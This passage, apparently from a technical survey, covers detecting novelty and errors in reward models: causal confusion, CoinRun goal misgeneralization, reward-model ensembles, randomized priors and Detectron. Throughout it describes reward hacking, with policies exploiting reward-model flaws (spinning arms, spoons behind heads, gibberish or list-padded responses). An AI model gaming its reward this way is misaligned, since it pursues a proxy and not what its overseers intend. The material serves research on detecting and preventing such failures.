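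None of these targets was a reward, but a reward model is also a network that predicts one number, so we can infer that its features would probably collapse towards a line too. If so, a model that predicts distance and blueness separately should keep two dimensions, which would make the tarpaulin easier to detect. Training would not push either model to keep information about the wetness of the ground.

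We can also infer that a collapsed reward model would miss an unmentioned feature that never varied in its training data. The linear example and the tests on narrow image datasets, which used labels in place of rewards, support this inference. In Lavaland, every planner did worse with a terrain classifier than with raw observations, but this is only a partial parallel because Lavaland tested planning rather than novelty detection.

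The closest test on an actual reward model seems at first to show that task training keeps the information needed to detect novelty. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model for language-model responses, trained with an information bottleneck. After a language model had trained against it, some responses earned high reward by exploiting the reward model's flaws. These responses lay far from ordinary ones in the reward model's compressed features and could be detected by their Mahalanobis distance.

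A compressed representation can therefore expose some failures of a reward. But a response that exploits a reward model has to change some feature of the input that affects the model's score, as the tarpaulin changes the blueness of the frame, and compression keeps those features. GPT-4 labelled the exploitative responses by looking for common patterns of exploitation, so the test would tend to miss a response that was harmful in a way neither the reward model nor the list of patterns covered.

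A direct test for features the designed reward omits could copy the DINOv2 comparison. One would train a reward model in a single yard from a pretrained network, keep a frozen copy of that network, and apply the same nearest-neighbour score to both when the cement is wet and at dusk. The designed reward depends on neither wet cement nor dusk, so if the argument from class labels carries over, reward training should make the wet cement harder to detect and might also reduce false alarms at dusk.

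## Causes of reward and features that merely accompany it

Training on reward keeps the features that predicted reward in the training data, whether or not they caused it. The yard robot's designed reward depends on blueness only because the platform happened to be blue. A detector that measured novelty only in the causes of reward would ignore dusk and anything else that merely accompanies success. But past rewards alone often don't reveal the causes, and even a detector that identifies them correctly can miss an error in the designed reward.

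### Parents and interventions

A causal graph has an arrow from one quantity to another if changing the first, with everything else in the graph held fixed, changes the second. The causal parents of a reward are the quantities with arrows into it. For the yard robot, the arrows are

$$b \leftarrow p \rightarrow r \leftarrow c, \qquad d \rightarrow r, \qquad b \rightarrow \hat r \leftarrow d$$

where, as before, $p$ stands for being on the platform, $c$ for driving through wet cement, $d$ for distance and $b$ for blueness. (The robot's position, which determines both $p$ and $d$, is left out.) The intended reward $r$ has the parents $p$, $c$ and $d$, while the designed reward $\hat r$ has the parents $b$ and $d$. Blueness rises with the intended reward because standing on the platform raises both.

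An intervention sets one quantity from outside, whatever its usual causes would have made it. On every training trip with $b = 0.5$, the intended reward was 5. Suppose the designer parks the robot 2 metres from the platform and slides a blue cloth under it that fills half the frame. The intended reward stays at −2:

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid b = 0.5] = 5, \qquad \mathbb{E}[r \mid \mathrm{do}(b = 0.5),\, d = 2] = -2$$

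The designed reward rises from −2 to 3. One afternoon with a cloth therefore reveals the mistake that ordinary trips could not.

### CoinRun

The standard demonstration of this problem uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. In each level, a character starts at the far left, has to avoid obstacles, and gets a reward only for collecting a coin beside the wall at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels, then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

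The reward function was correct. It gave 10 for the coin and nothing for the wall, so the designed and intended rewards agreed in the new levels too, and the mistake was in what the agent had learned. The same ambiguity would arise for a reward model trained on the same levels, but there the mistake would be in the designed reward.

Langosco and colleagues examined the agent's critic, which predicts future reward, separately from its actor, which chooses the moves. The critic gave much higher values at the end of a level than elsewhere, and in a comparison of 950 images the coin made no discernible difference to those values. When the experimenters made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's value was highest just before the wall. Training on the same correct reward had taught the critic to assign high values near the wall and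 the actor to move right.

A feature that contributes to reward can also mislead an agent. In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Keys still caused reward, but the value of one more key depended on how many chests were left.

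### Three detectors for a moved coin

Suppose CoinRun levels in training were between 40 and 60 blocks long, with the coin always at the end. Each of three detectors tracks one quantity and raises an alarm when that quantity leaves the range seen in training.

| New level | Coin position | End of level | Gap between them | Does running to the end reliably collect the coin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
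| Coin at 45, end at 55 | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm | No |
| Coin at 20, end at 55 | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm | No |
| Coin at 70, end at 70 | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm | Yes |

Coin position is the true cause of reward, yet a detector that uses it misses the first level and needlessly flags the third. Only a detector that uses the gap is right on every level. A Mahalanobis score on both positions would also flag the first level, because the gap hardly varied in training. A density that treats the positions as independent, like the one Martin and colleagues use for their pseudocounts, would miss that level.

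The gap was easy to choose because we already knew what would go wrong. A designer who doesn't know this could monitor every pair of features, but 100 features form 4,950 pairs. If each pair had a false-alarm rate of 1%, a familiar scene would set off about 50 false alarms on average. Most broken relations would also be harmless, since a broken relation matters only if something the agent relies on has used one feature in place of the other.

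The detector also needs a representation that contains both features. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Asking consistently improved performance, but agents that used their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after making a mistake. Further tests suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all. If so, no score computed from it could reveal that the coin was no longer at the end of the level. The previous section inferred this kind of information loss from image classifiers. These tests are direct evidence of it in an agent, and the missing information concerns the coin, which the reward depended on.

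### Errors that the true causes do not reveal

For the yard robot, we can write down exactly what a detector has to notice. Subtracting the intended reward from the designed one gives

$$\hat r - r = (10b - 5p) + 20c$$

Distance cancels because both functions depend on it in the same way. The bracket is zero as long as blueness accompanies the platform, and the last term is zero as long as there is no cement.

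When the robot parks on the blue tarpaulin 2 metres from the platform, a detector given only the true causes of the intended reward, $(p, d, c)$, receives $(0, 2, 0)$. These are the same values as on a training trip that stopped 2 metres short, so the detector raises no alarm, although the designed reward is 10 points too high. The tarpaulin changed an input to the designed reward but none of the causes of the intended reward.

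A detector on the designed reward's inputs, $(b, d)$, has the opposite weakness, since it catches the tarpaulin but misses the cement. To catch both errors, a detector needs the parents of both functions and the relation between $b$ and $p$.

If the designer had written $5p - d$ and given the robot a reliable platform sensor, the tarpaulin would be as harmless as the dusk, and flagging it would be a false alarm.

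### Causal confusion in learned rewards

Designers often train a reward model on comparisons instead of writing a formula. Someone sees two runs, $\tau_A$ and $\tau_B$, and says which is better. The usual model of these answers is

$$P(\tau_B \text{ preferred}) = \frac{\exp r(\tau_B)}{\exp r(\tau_A) + \exp r(\tau_B)}$$

and training looks for the reward function $r$ that makes the recorded answers most probable.

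Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested how well preference-based reward learning works when the true reward is known. For each of three simulated robot tasks, they used the true reward to generate 52,326 comparisons between runs of an expert policy with varying amounts of random action mixed in. They trained a reward model on these comparisons, then trained a policy on the reward model. Test accuracy is the share of new comparisons that the reward model got right.

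| Task | Test accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target with an arm | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the policy that failed than for the one trained on the true reward, so poor optimization did not cause the failures.

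In the reaching task, the true reward depends only on the arm's torques and the fingertip's position relative to the target. The reward model also received distractor features such as joint angles and angular velocities. Fast rotation was slightly more common in good training states, and the policy learned to fold the arm and spin it. Removing the distractors greatly improved performance.

Removing features that merely accompany reward did not help with feeding, because the model's error involved a real cause. In nearly all the training runs, the spoon approached the person from the front, so the signed difference between spoon and mouth predicted reward as well as the distance between them. The model learned the signed version, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. A detector given only the information that the spoon's relative position causes reward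 could still have caught this, since the spoon had rarely been behind the head in training.

Tien and colleagues also deliberately hid a cause of reward from the reward model. In a version of the feeding task where the learned reward had led to 97.3% success, they removed the information about the food from the reward model's input, and success fell to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted view still succeeded 99.0% of the time, so the robot could feed someone without seeing the food, but the reward model needed that information. Without it, the reward model put more weight on a joint angle and on parts of the action that have no effect on the true reward, so leaving out a cause had created new spurious correlates.

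Hiding the feature also sent the robot further from the reward model's training data. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the reward model's training states from those the policy visited, and used it to estimate the divergence between the two. The estimate was 4.7 with the food visible and 45.7 with it hidden. This is encouraging for novelty detection, because the misbehaviour should have been easy to notice in the remaining features. But when they subtracted a divergence penalty from the learned reward, performance got worse, apparently because the policy learned to exploit the classifier as well.

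Imperfect correlations can cause reward confusion. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces six grid-world tasks with planted correlates. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves. The water is calm once the agent reaches the goal and stops, so a reward model may learn to assign high reward to calm water, which the agent can get by standing still anywhere. In the other three, the goal's position or the key's colour is misleading in 90% of training environments.

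The IMPEC method chooses the recorded run whose rank would give the most information about the reward network's weights, then collects comparisons until it can insert that run into a sorted list. Each insertion also determines how the run compares with every other run in the list. On a task with a lava barrier, IMPEC's average return over five runs was 17.7, compared with 8.7 for ordinary preference learning. The evidence is modest, because only one of the six tasks gave a p-value below 0.05. In a larger comparison, IMPEC failed in 2 of 25 runs and the ordinary method in 6, and the ordinary method needed ten times as much data to become equally consistent. IMPEC can choose only among recorded runs, so it helps when some of them already separate the goal from its correlate.

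### CausalRM

Reward models for language models have similar correlates, such as the length of a response. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes CausalRM, which aims to separate causes from correlates without a list of either. It splits the network's features $h$ into a causal part $z^c$ and a non-causal part $z^{nc}$. A linear function computes the reward from $z^c$ alone. Training fits a second function to predict the preferred response from $z^{nc}$, and changes the encoder to make that prediction fail. The two parts together must reconstruct $h$, so $z^{nc}$ has to hold the information that $z^c$ leaves out, and a compression penalty discourages unnecessary information in $z^c$.

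In one experiment, the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" was added to 80% of the preferred responses in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. At test time the phrase appeared equally often in both. The standard reward model's accuracy was 59.2%, which was 11.4 points lower than after training on clean data. CausalRM's accuracy was 70.6%, a drop of only 1.7 points. CausalRM's rewards also hardly varied with the length of mathematical answers. On mathematics problems from other datasets, it ranked 85.6% of pairs correctly, compared with 83.0% for the standard model.

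The word "causal" overstates what the training objective can identify, because the objective contains no interventions. It separates information by whether that information helps predict preference labels. If the phrase was added independently to each response, then in about a third of training pairs either both responses had it or neither did, and in another 4% only the rejected response had it. The model had to learn from something else in those pairs. If the phrase had been in every preferred response and no rejected one, it would have predicted the labels perfectly, and nothing in the objective would have kept it out of $z^c$.

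Yang and colleagues did not use either part for novelty detection. Measuring novelty only in $z^c$ would protect against spurious correlates to the extent that the reward does not depend on $z^{nc}$, but not against a harmful property of responses that never affected the preference labels.

### Separating features that always agree

Suppose two features satisfy $z_1 = z_2$ in all the training data $D$. Two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ that agree whenever $z_1 = z_2$ then give the data the same probability, and by Bayes' rule

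$$\frac{P(R_1 \mid D)}{P(R_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)}$$

A million more examples of the same kind would not change the ratio. This is also why the robot in Lavaland could not determine which of its two sensors was reliable. Only the learner's prior or the biases of its training can decide between the two functions. In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents trained to reach a yellow line later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89% of the time, although the training reward had favoured neither colour nor shape.

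Varied training environments help by including cases where the cause of reward appears without the features that usually accompany it. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find it anywhere. But some tasks need more variety than others, and in one of the mazes agents kept using location until the cheese had appeared over quite a large region.

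In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why a few such levels may not be enough. They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal does badly on the true one. With returns scaled between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in a distinguishing level and nothing in the others. If distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training, the policy's average loss is at most $\alpha$. Training that stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average return can therefore settle on the proxy whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$.

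Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent's regret is highest, since an agent that pursues the proxy has high regret in distinguishing levels. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum then stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under every distribution of levels. In two of three maze games, training on randomly drawn levels produced agents that pursued the proxy until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the third, the threshold was about 1%. The strongest regret-based method worked at every positive share they tested, down to 0.001%, although it had to know the best possible return exactly. When there were no distinguishing levels, it also needed a level editor that could create them.

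All of this assumes that the reward signal is correct in the distinguishing levels, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out. If the yard robot trained among blue tarpaulins with the reward $10b - d$, parking on them would earn the most reward, and its measured regret would be zero. More varied training would only make the robot repeat this mistake more reliably.

Deliberate interventions are more efficient than chance variation. Suppose 100 features always agree and exactly one of them causes the reward. An experimenter who can set each feature freely can change half of the remaining candidates at a time and see whether the reward changes too. Seven experiments are enough, because $2^7 = 128$ is more than 100. Real features are rarely so easy to change separately, and the experimenter must be able to observe the intended reward.

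Asking the designer can reveal which feature causes reward. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) let an agent explore 50 *CoinRun* levels in which the coin had been moved, without giving it any reward. Their algorithm then produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin, along with a high-scoring image for each. A person who picks the right image provides one bit of information.

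| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Script that always moves right | 55.5% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.1% |
| Agent that maximizes the average of both candidates | 65.4% |
| Agent that uses the candidate a person chose | 71.7% |

The algorithm belongs to a company where some of the researchers work, and the paper does not disclose how the algorithm forms the candidates. The last agent also trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, so some of its advantage may come from practice there. Even so, the experiment shows that a good question can take little effort once the right candidates exist. When candidates that agree in training disagree on a new scene, the disagreement can also serve as a warning before anyone answers. Ensembles of reward models are based on this idea.

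### What reward labels cannot recover

Better causal discovery will not show that wet cement matters if the labels come from the designed reward $\hat r$. Suppose the designer runs perfect experiments in the yard, moving tarpaulins and pouring cement, and scores each trip with the robot's own reward function. She will correctly find that blueness and distance cause reward and that cement doesn't, because the experiments identify the parents of $\hat r$.

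Human judgments can do better because they may reflect the intended reward, but only if cement varies in the scenes people judge, people notice the damage, and the model's inputs record it. In the feeding task, the labels depended on the food and the food varied from run to run, but the reward model still failed because its inputs did not include the food. The yard fails the first condition because there was no cement in training. A designer asked to choose between blueness and the platform would answer correctly, but that question does not cover cement.

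## Disagreement among reward models as a novelty signal

Training the same reward model several times produces alternative reward functions without anyone having to propose them. The resulting models fit the training data about equally well but may assign different rewards to an unfamiliar scene, and the spread of those rewards can serve as a novelty score. Whether this score rises for wet cement depends on what makes the models differ.

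### From several models to one score

A common recipe comes from Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five models to score a language model's responses, using identical data and the same pretrained network. Only the random seed differed, which changed the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the examples. Training each model on a different part of the data is another option. With $K$ models $r_1,\dots,r_K$ and mean output $\bar r$, the score is the standard deviation of the outputs:

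$$u(x) = \sqrt{\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x)-\bar r(x)\big)^2}$$

Outputs of 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 give a score of 0.08, while outputs of −3, 5 and 7 give 4.3.

The models' rewards must first be comparable. A model trained on comparisons learns only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, so adding the same constant to both rewards leaves its fit unchanged. Two models can therefore differ by 3 points on every response to a prompt and still rank the responses identically. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) limit this constant with a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each training pair towards zero. Rescaling each model's rewards to the same overall mean and spread is simpler, but can leave constant differences between the models on individual prompts.

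This score is appealing because it depends only on predicted rewards. If sunset changes no model's output, the score is the same at dusk as at noon, however many pixels have changed. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make a related point about exploration bonuses based on visit counts. Even in a linear problem, an input's rarity can be a poor guide to how uncertain its reward is.

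Disagreement also misses a change that shifts every model's output equally. If all the models have learned to subtract one point for each metre from the platform, they all predict −40 for a robot that stays 40 metres away. A distance score would flag that scene because the robot never went beyond 15 metres in training.

Disagreement can also flag the blue tarpaulin as novel, provided the models receive both blueness $b$ and the platform indicator $p$. On the platform $b = 0.5$ and $p = 1$, so a linear model fits the training trips whenever its weights satisfy $0.5w_b + w_p = 5$. Two such models have weights $(w_b, w_p)$ of (10, 0) and (0, 5). For parking on the tarpaulin 2 metres away, the first predicts 8 and the second predicts −2, a difference of 10 points.

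### The linear blind spot

Let $c$ be 1 on wet cement and 0 elsewhere, and let $x$ hold the robot's other features. Each model predicts $r_k(x,c) = w_k^\top x + v_k c$ and learns by gradient descent on its squared error over the training data. The gradient for the cement weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_k} = 2\sum_i \big(r_k(x_i,c_i) - y_i\big)\,c_i = 0$$

because $c_i = 0$ in every training example. The weight $v_k$ therefore keeps its random starting value. If those values have standard deviation $s$ and the models have learned the same $w$, their outputs are identical on dry paving and have a standard deviation of about $s$ on wet cement. The alarm goes off even though nobody ever labelled cement.

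The size of $s$ comes from the initialization, though, not from the 20-point penalty for the cement. Autumn leaves would produce the same disagreement if they were absent from training, and so would dusk if the robot trained only at noon. As with the bisimulation encoder, the models learn to ignore a harmless change only if training included enough of that variation.

Weight decay removes the signal. Adding a penalty $\mu v_k^2$ to the loss makes each gradient step of size $\eta$ multiply the weight by $1 - 2\eta\mu$, so after $t$ steps the disagreement on wet cement is

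$$s\,(1-2\eta\mu)^t$$

With $2\eta\mu = 0.002$, about 14% of it remains after 1,000 steps and 0.25% after 3,000. All the models then give a trip through cement the same reward as a trip over dry paving.

The disagreement about the tarpaulin disappears as well. Weight decay favours the smallest pair of weights that satisfies $0.5w_b + w_p = 5$, which is (2, 4). Every model then predicts a reward of about 0 for parking on the tarpaulin, although the intended reward is −2.

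A shared encoder can have the same effect without any weight decay. If each model applies its own weights $a_k$ to the same features $\varphi$, the difference between its outputs on a wet and a dry scene is

$$a_k^\top\big(\varphi(x_{\text{wet}})-\varphi(x_{\text{dry}})\big)$$

This is zero for every $k$ if the encoder has dropped wetness, so adding more output layers does not help. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on combining reward models, describes ensembles that save computation by sharing one network among several linear outputs. It also cites a comparison in which ensembles were more effective against reward hacking when each member had its own small trained changes inside the network (LoRA).

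### Randomized priors

Osband and colleagues noticed the same weakness in agents that explore by using disagreement. If an agent has received only zero rewards, every member of its ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere, and nothing unfamiliar attracts the agent any more. Their remedy is to add a fixed random function $p_k$ to each trainable network $f_k$, so that the member's prediction is

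$$r_k(x) = f_k(x) + p_k(x)$$

Training adjusts only $f_k$, usually on a slightly different version of the data for each member. On familiar inputs, $f_k$ learns to compensate for the random function $p_k$, so the members agree. On unfamiliar inputs, nothing trains $f_k$ to cancel $p_k$, so the members can disagree.

In a linear model this procedure is exact Bayesian inference. For each member, draw random weights $\tilde\theta_k$ with variance $s^2$, add noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the labels to get $\tilde y_i$, and compute

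$$\theta_k = \tilde\theta_k + \arg\min_\theta\; \sum_i \big(\tilde y_i - (\tilde\theta_k+\theta)^\top x_i\big)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Osband and colleagues show that $\theta_k$ is a sample from the posterior over the weights. For cement, the data do not constrain the trainable weight, so the penalty drives it to zero and only the fixed random weight remains. The disagreement therefore stays at $s$ however long training lasts, just as the lava weight kept its prior in inverse reward design.

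The main experiments tested exploration. In one, an agent had to find the single rewarding sequence of moves among $2^N$, with a small penalty for each correct move before the end. Only the ensemble with added random functions kept succeeding as $N$ grew to 60. Pulling each member's weights towards their own random starting values is equivalent to adding random functions in the linear case, but it did not scale in neural networks. *Diverse Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Weng, 2023) reports better sample efficiency from random functions designed to differ as much as possible.

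Support for detecting novelty this way is mostly theoretical. *Scalable Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Operator Networks using Randomized Priors* (2022) cites a proof that the method's uncertainty is conservative and can reliably reveal novel inputs.

But the random functions also react to harmless novelty. With little label noise, the variance of the linear ensemble at $x$ is

$$s^2\lVert x_\perp\rVert^2$$

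where $x_\perp$ is again the part of $x$ outside the span of the training data. This matches the linear version of random network distillation up to a constant, so on raw pixels the ensemble is just as sensitive to unfamiliar lighting. Applying the random functions to learned features would avoid this if the encoder ignores brightness, but then a loss of wetness in the encoder would again hide the cement.

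### Ensembles under optimization

Most experiments on reward ensembles test whether they prevent overoptimization, in which a policy's learned reward keeps rising while its true reward falls. Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. They had it label pairs of responses and trained much smaller reward models on those labels. In some runs, they first flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

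"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" compared three ways of combining the outputs of five reward models into one reward: the mean, the lowest output, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The simplest test was to generate up to 12,500 responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest combined reward. With noisy labels, overoptimization occurred with the mean but not with the other two, and ensembles improved the final true reward by up to about 75% over single models.

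In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization, but preventing it also required a small penalty for departing from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably lowered performance. Without label noise, disagreement among the reward models almost tripled when the policy optimized their mean reward. Optimization had moved the policy towards responses that the models scored differently, so disagreement detected that kind of novelty.

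However, this setup favours ensembles. The labels came from the same function that defined the true reward, so the test had no important omission like wet cement, and the flipped labels were random. The models' errors came largely from noise, limited data and limited model size, and such errors can differ between models.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks and found less protection. They also varied how early the models diverge by pretraining a language model five times with different seeds, then fine-tuning each version into five reward models. On familiar data the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points for any task and size.

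When the largest reward models each chose the best of 64 summaries, they gave their own choices an average reward of 2.88. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network gave those choices 2.63, and separately pretrained models gave them 2.35. Comparison with separately pretrained models therefore revealed more of the overestimation, though maybe not all of it.

The table shows the average reward of summaries after reinforcement learning with the weakest penalty for departing from the original policy. A larger reward model scored the summaries, and each ensemble used the mean of five outputs.

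| Size of each reward model | Single model | Separate fine-tuning | Separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |
| 770 million | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 220 million | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |

Separate pretraining helped most with the smaller models but did not solve the problem. With the smallest model, a penalty ten times stronger gave about −0.4 in all three columns, so even the most diverse ensemble did worse when the policy optimized it harder. A second evaluator, which had not been trained on the same preference data, found more reward hacking than the first.

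Some errors persisted because every reward model in the ensemble shared them. After optimization for helpfulness, about half the answers were lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages, although people had only slightly preferred longer summaries. In another task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers.

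The doubled summaries show the problem with ignoring changes that move every output equally. Each model can learn that slightly longer summaries are better and extend the pattern to lengths absent from the data, just as the yard models extend the penalty for distance to 40 metres. The score cannot distinguish the two cases because the models agree in both. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data.

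### Searching for disagreement

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement between two reward models indicates a poor response. On ordinary responses, disagreement had a correlation of only −0.05 with the true reward. They then trained a language model to produce responses that scored high on one reward model and low on the other, and on these the correlation was −0.70. This stronger correlation is partly due to how they made the responses, since a low score from a model trained on the true reward's labels already suggests low quality. Still, the results support flagging high disagreement more than penalizing every small difference.

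The same search found errors in large reward models that were among the best available. One gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, another to text with gibberish in the middle, and a third to text without punctuation. Human judges confirmed 79% to 100% of the attacks, depending on the model. Few of the attacks worked on another model, which is encouraging for ensembles, but the search favours errors that models don't share.

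Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these responses to the training data as rejected examples and retrained the reward model. Policies could then train about three times as long before reward hacking appeared. After two rounds, the search could no longer find exploitable disagreement, but errors common to both models could remain, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

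Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the errors that cause disagreement from those that survive averaging. Suppose $J$ reward models have errors with mean zero, equal variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$, and no constant differences between their scores. The variance of the error in their mean and the expected disagreement $D$ (the variance across models) are

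$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\Big(\frac1J + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\Big), \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho)$$

For five models with $\sigma^2 = 1$, the formulas give these values.

| Correlation of errors | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

The two quantities always add up to $\sigma^2$. As the models share more of their error, their average becomes less reliable and their disagreement falls.

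No statistic computed from the scores alone can reveal an error that all the models share. Each score is the intended reward plus an error, $r_j = q + e_j$. Adding any amount $h$ to the intended reward and subtracting it from every error leaves all the scores unchanged. If five models give a trip through wet cement a reward of 5, the intended reward may be 5 with no error, or −15 with an error of 20 in every model. Detecting the shared error therefore requires outside evidence about the intended reward.

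Optimization makes shared error more harmful. Afrin and Shihab show that when an agent picks the option with the highest mean score from $n$ options, the expected overestimate is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)\ln n}$ for Gaussian errors. With 32 options, this bound is 1.2 for the independent models in the table and 2.5 for those with a correlation of 0.9.

In tests on real evaluators, four models reduced error about as much as 1.5 independent ones would. On school mathematics problems, choosing answers by the mean score of five models raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over single models, and none of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly beat the mean. The language model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the gain may be a different size elsewhere.

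Outside evidence has errors of its own. If a designer measures all the models against one noisy inspector, the inspector's mistakes look like an error that every model shares. Afrin and Shihab propose using two measures of quality whose errors, $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$, are independent of each other and of the models' errors. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(e_i-\eta_1,\; e_j-\eta_2) = \mathrm{Cov}(e_i,e_j)$$

and the inspectors' errors drop out. Two inspectors who both overlook cement would violate the assumption.

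### Detectron

An ordinary ensemble depends on random differences that training leaves between its models. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduced Detectron, a method for classifiers that deliberately trains models to disagree on new data. Detectron aims to detect harmful covariate shift, meaning classical covariate shift that may make a classifier less accurate.

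The test starts with a trained classifier $f$, its labelled training data $P$ and a small unlabelled batch $Q$ from the new setting. It trains a second classifier $g$ of the same kind to get $P$ right and to differ from $f$ on $Q$. Up to a constant factor, the loss is

$$\mathcal L = \sum_{(x,y)\in P}\ell\big(g(x),y\big) + \lambda\sum_{x\in Q}\tilde\ell\big(g(x),f(x)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, and $\tilde\ell$ is low when $g$ spreads its probability over the classes that $f$ did not choose. Setting $\lambda = 1/(|Q|+1)$ gives priority to the training data. With ten new inputs, disagreeing on all of them counts 10/11 as much as one correct answer on $P$.

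The test then removes the inputs on which $g$ differs from $f$ and trains another classifier on the rest, up to five classifiers in total. The score is the share of $Q$ on which any of them disagreed with $f$. The classifiers can disagree with $f$ even on familiar inputs, so Ginsberg and colleagues repeat the procedure on 100 familiar batches and raise an alarm if the new score exceeds 95% of the familiar batches' scores. A variant compares the entropy of the classifiers' average predictions.

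They tested newly collected CIFAR-10 images, tissue slides from other hospitals and records of heart patients from other health systems. The table gives the share of shifted ten-input batches that each method detected at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Method | New CIFAR-10 images | Tissue slides | Heart patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble, disagreement | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary ensemble, entropy | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
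| A version of the Mahalanobis score | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Detectron, disagreement | 0.37 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| Detectron, entropy | 0.35 | 0.97 | 0.45 |

On the slides, ordinary disagreement detected only 13% of shifts even with 50 inputs, so searching for disagreement detected many shifts that varying the random seed missed. But all three shifts reduced accuracy, and the false-alarm rate was measured on unshifted data, so the results don't show whether Detectron ignores harmless changes.

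In principle, the training recipe determines which changes the disagreement signal ignores. If training includes random changes in brightness, $g$ must classify correctly at every brightness, so it cannot easily use lighting to disagree with $f$. If the robot trained only at noon, $g$ can disagree with $f$ at dusk as easily as it can on wet cement.

### Applying Detectron to rewards

In the linear yard model, the search can overcome weight decay. The batch $Q$ contains wet cement, so the cement weight now receives a gradient, and changing it does not affect the fit to dry training trips. But Detectron as published works only for classifiers. Ginsberg and colleagues suggest extending it to numerical predictions by training the second model to maximize its error, but leave this for future work.

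A literal version would need a limit on the disagreement. Suppose $Q$ has $m$ wet scenes and the second model differs from the first only by a weight $v$ on cement. Squared disagreement minus weight decay is then $(m-\mu)v^2$, which grows without limit in $v$ whenever $m > \mu$. The designer would have to cap $v$, and the cap would determine the size of the signal.

Using comparisons is simpler, because a reward model that predicts which of two runs is better is already a two-class classifier. One could train a second model to fit all the recorded comparisons but reverse the first model's preferences on pairs of new runs. For example, given a straight path through cement and a detour, the second model could rank the detour higher by assigning cement a negative weight. A reversed preference is also closer to regret than a difference in predicted value is, because adding the same amount to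 every route's value changes the predictions but not which route is chosen.

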